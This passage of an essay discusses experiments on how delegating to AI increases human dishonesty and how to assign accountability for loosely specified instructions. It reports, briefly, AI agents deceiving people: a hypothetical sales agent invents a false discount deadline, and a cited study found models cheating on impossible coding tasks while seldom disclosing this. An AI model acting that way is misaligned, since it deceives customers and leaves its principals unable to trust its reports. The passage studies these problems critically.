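Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that most people want to think of themselves as honest. Typing a six after seeing a two makes that difficult. Turning a dial towards profit leads to the same false report without the principal having to state it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* refers to a "convenient moral distance".

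A rival explanation is diffused responsibility, meaning that people feel less responsible when someone or something else carries out the act. It probably accounts for part of the result, because honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent even when people used explicit rules, which leave nothing vague. The researchers had not expected this drop. But a machine did the reporting in all three delegation conditions, so its involvement alone cannot explain the further fall from 75 to 15 percent.

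Convenience might be a reason to delegate, but it explains even less about why people choose profit over accuracy, since setting the dial to accuracy takes no more effort. In the third and fourth studies, 74 percent of people said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it, including most of those who had cheated.

It is harder to rule out that participants took the dial as permission. The researchers put "maximize profit" on it, and some participants may have concluded that this was an acceptable goal. Changing the label to "fully prioritize profit" made no difference, but the new label still presented profit as an option. The results from written instructions also fit this explanation. Participants could be as vague as they liked in a blank text box, and Scientific American quotes one who wrote, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Yet by their own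 account, people who used the text box asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote explicit rules. Vagueness may tempt people mainly when someone else supplies the vague words.

Another possibility is that principals understated what they had asked for. Independent readers thought 40 percent of the written instructions requested cheating, compared with 25 percent by the principals' own account. Most of the difference came from requests to cheat a little. This fits the idea that vague wording helps people deceive themselves, though the readers may just have been suspicious. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern. So the experiments show that how people give instructions affects cheating. It is plausible that this happens because some ways of giving instructions let people keep a clear conscience, but the evidence for that is indirect.

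The stakes were tiny. A participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, and in the first two studies the lie cost only the researchers money. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but people outside a laboratory can also lose a job or go to prison. Behaviour in the dice game does predict some real misconduct, such as dodging fares on public transport, though that is also a small offence. Bartling and Fischbacher's principals stood to gain 12 francs from an unfair split, and Purcell and colleagues added a real victim, so the general pattern does not depend on tiny stakes, although the exact rates may.

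Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people were more generous when they acted through artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. The effect of delegation therefore depends largely on what people stand to gain and how they instruct the agent.

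### Accountability when the task is specified loosely

Suppose a sales director tells a software agent to "get renewals up this quarter", and it falsely tells customers that a discount is about to end. She may have trusted it to be honest, or she may have hoped for something like this and been careful not to ask. Her instruction is the same in both cases, so anyone holding her to account cannot tell from the instruction alone which is true.

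The safeguards suggest that a better question is why she did not rule out the lie. Adding "don't tell customers anything untrue" would have taken her a few seconds, and in the dice game a ban in the principal's own message worked best. Leaving the sentence out counts against her if she could easily foresee the lie, but it shows very little if the agent found a trick nobody in her position would have thought of. In that case, the company that built the agent may have more to explain.

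It also matters whether the principal wanted to know how the agent got its results. She may stop checking out of confidence or neglect, but also because ignorance is useful to her. Some software makes it easy to stay ignorant. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which set models impossible coding tasks, the models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 episodes of cheating. A sales director who sees only a rising graph can truthfully say that nobody told her about the false deadline, so a forum should ask what she would have found if she had looked.

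In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, recipients mostly punished the person who made the final choice. If people treat software the same way, much of the blame may go to software that loses nothing by being blamed. Purcell and colleagues found a more encouraging response among 300 observers who could pay to report a principal's instruction. A report cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity. The more unethical the instruction was, the more often observers reported it, whether the agent was a person or a machine. In the experiment, this reporting was enough to remove the extra harm from delegating to AI.

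Those observers could see how strongly the principal had put profit before accuracy. A colleague of the sales director would not see this in "Get renewals up", which contains no such setting. Unlike a quiet word to an employee, though, instructions typed into software leave a written record. An employer could make that record more useful by requiring managers to write down both the result they want and what the agent must not do, and by letting staff who see the instructions report them without risking their jobs.
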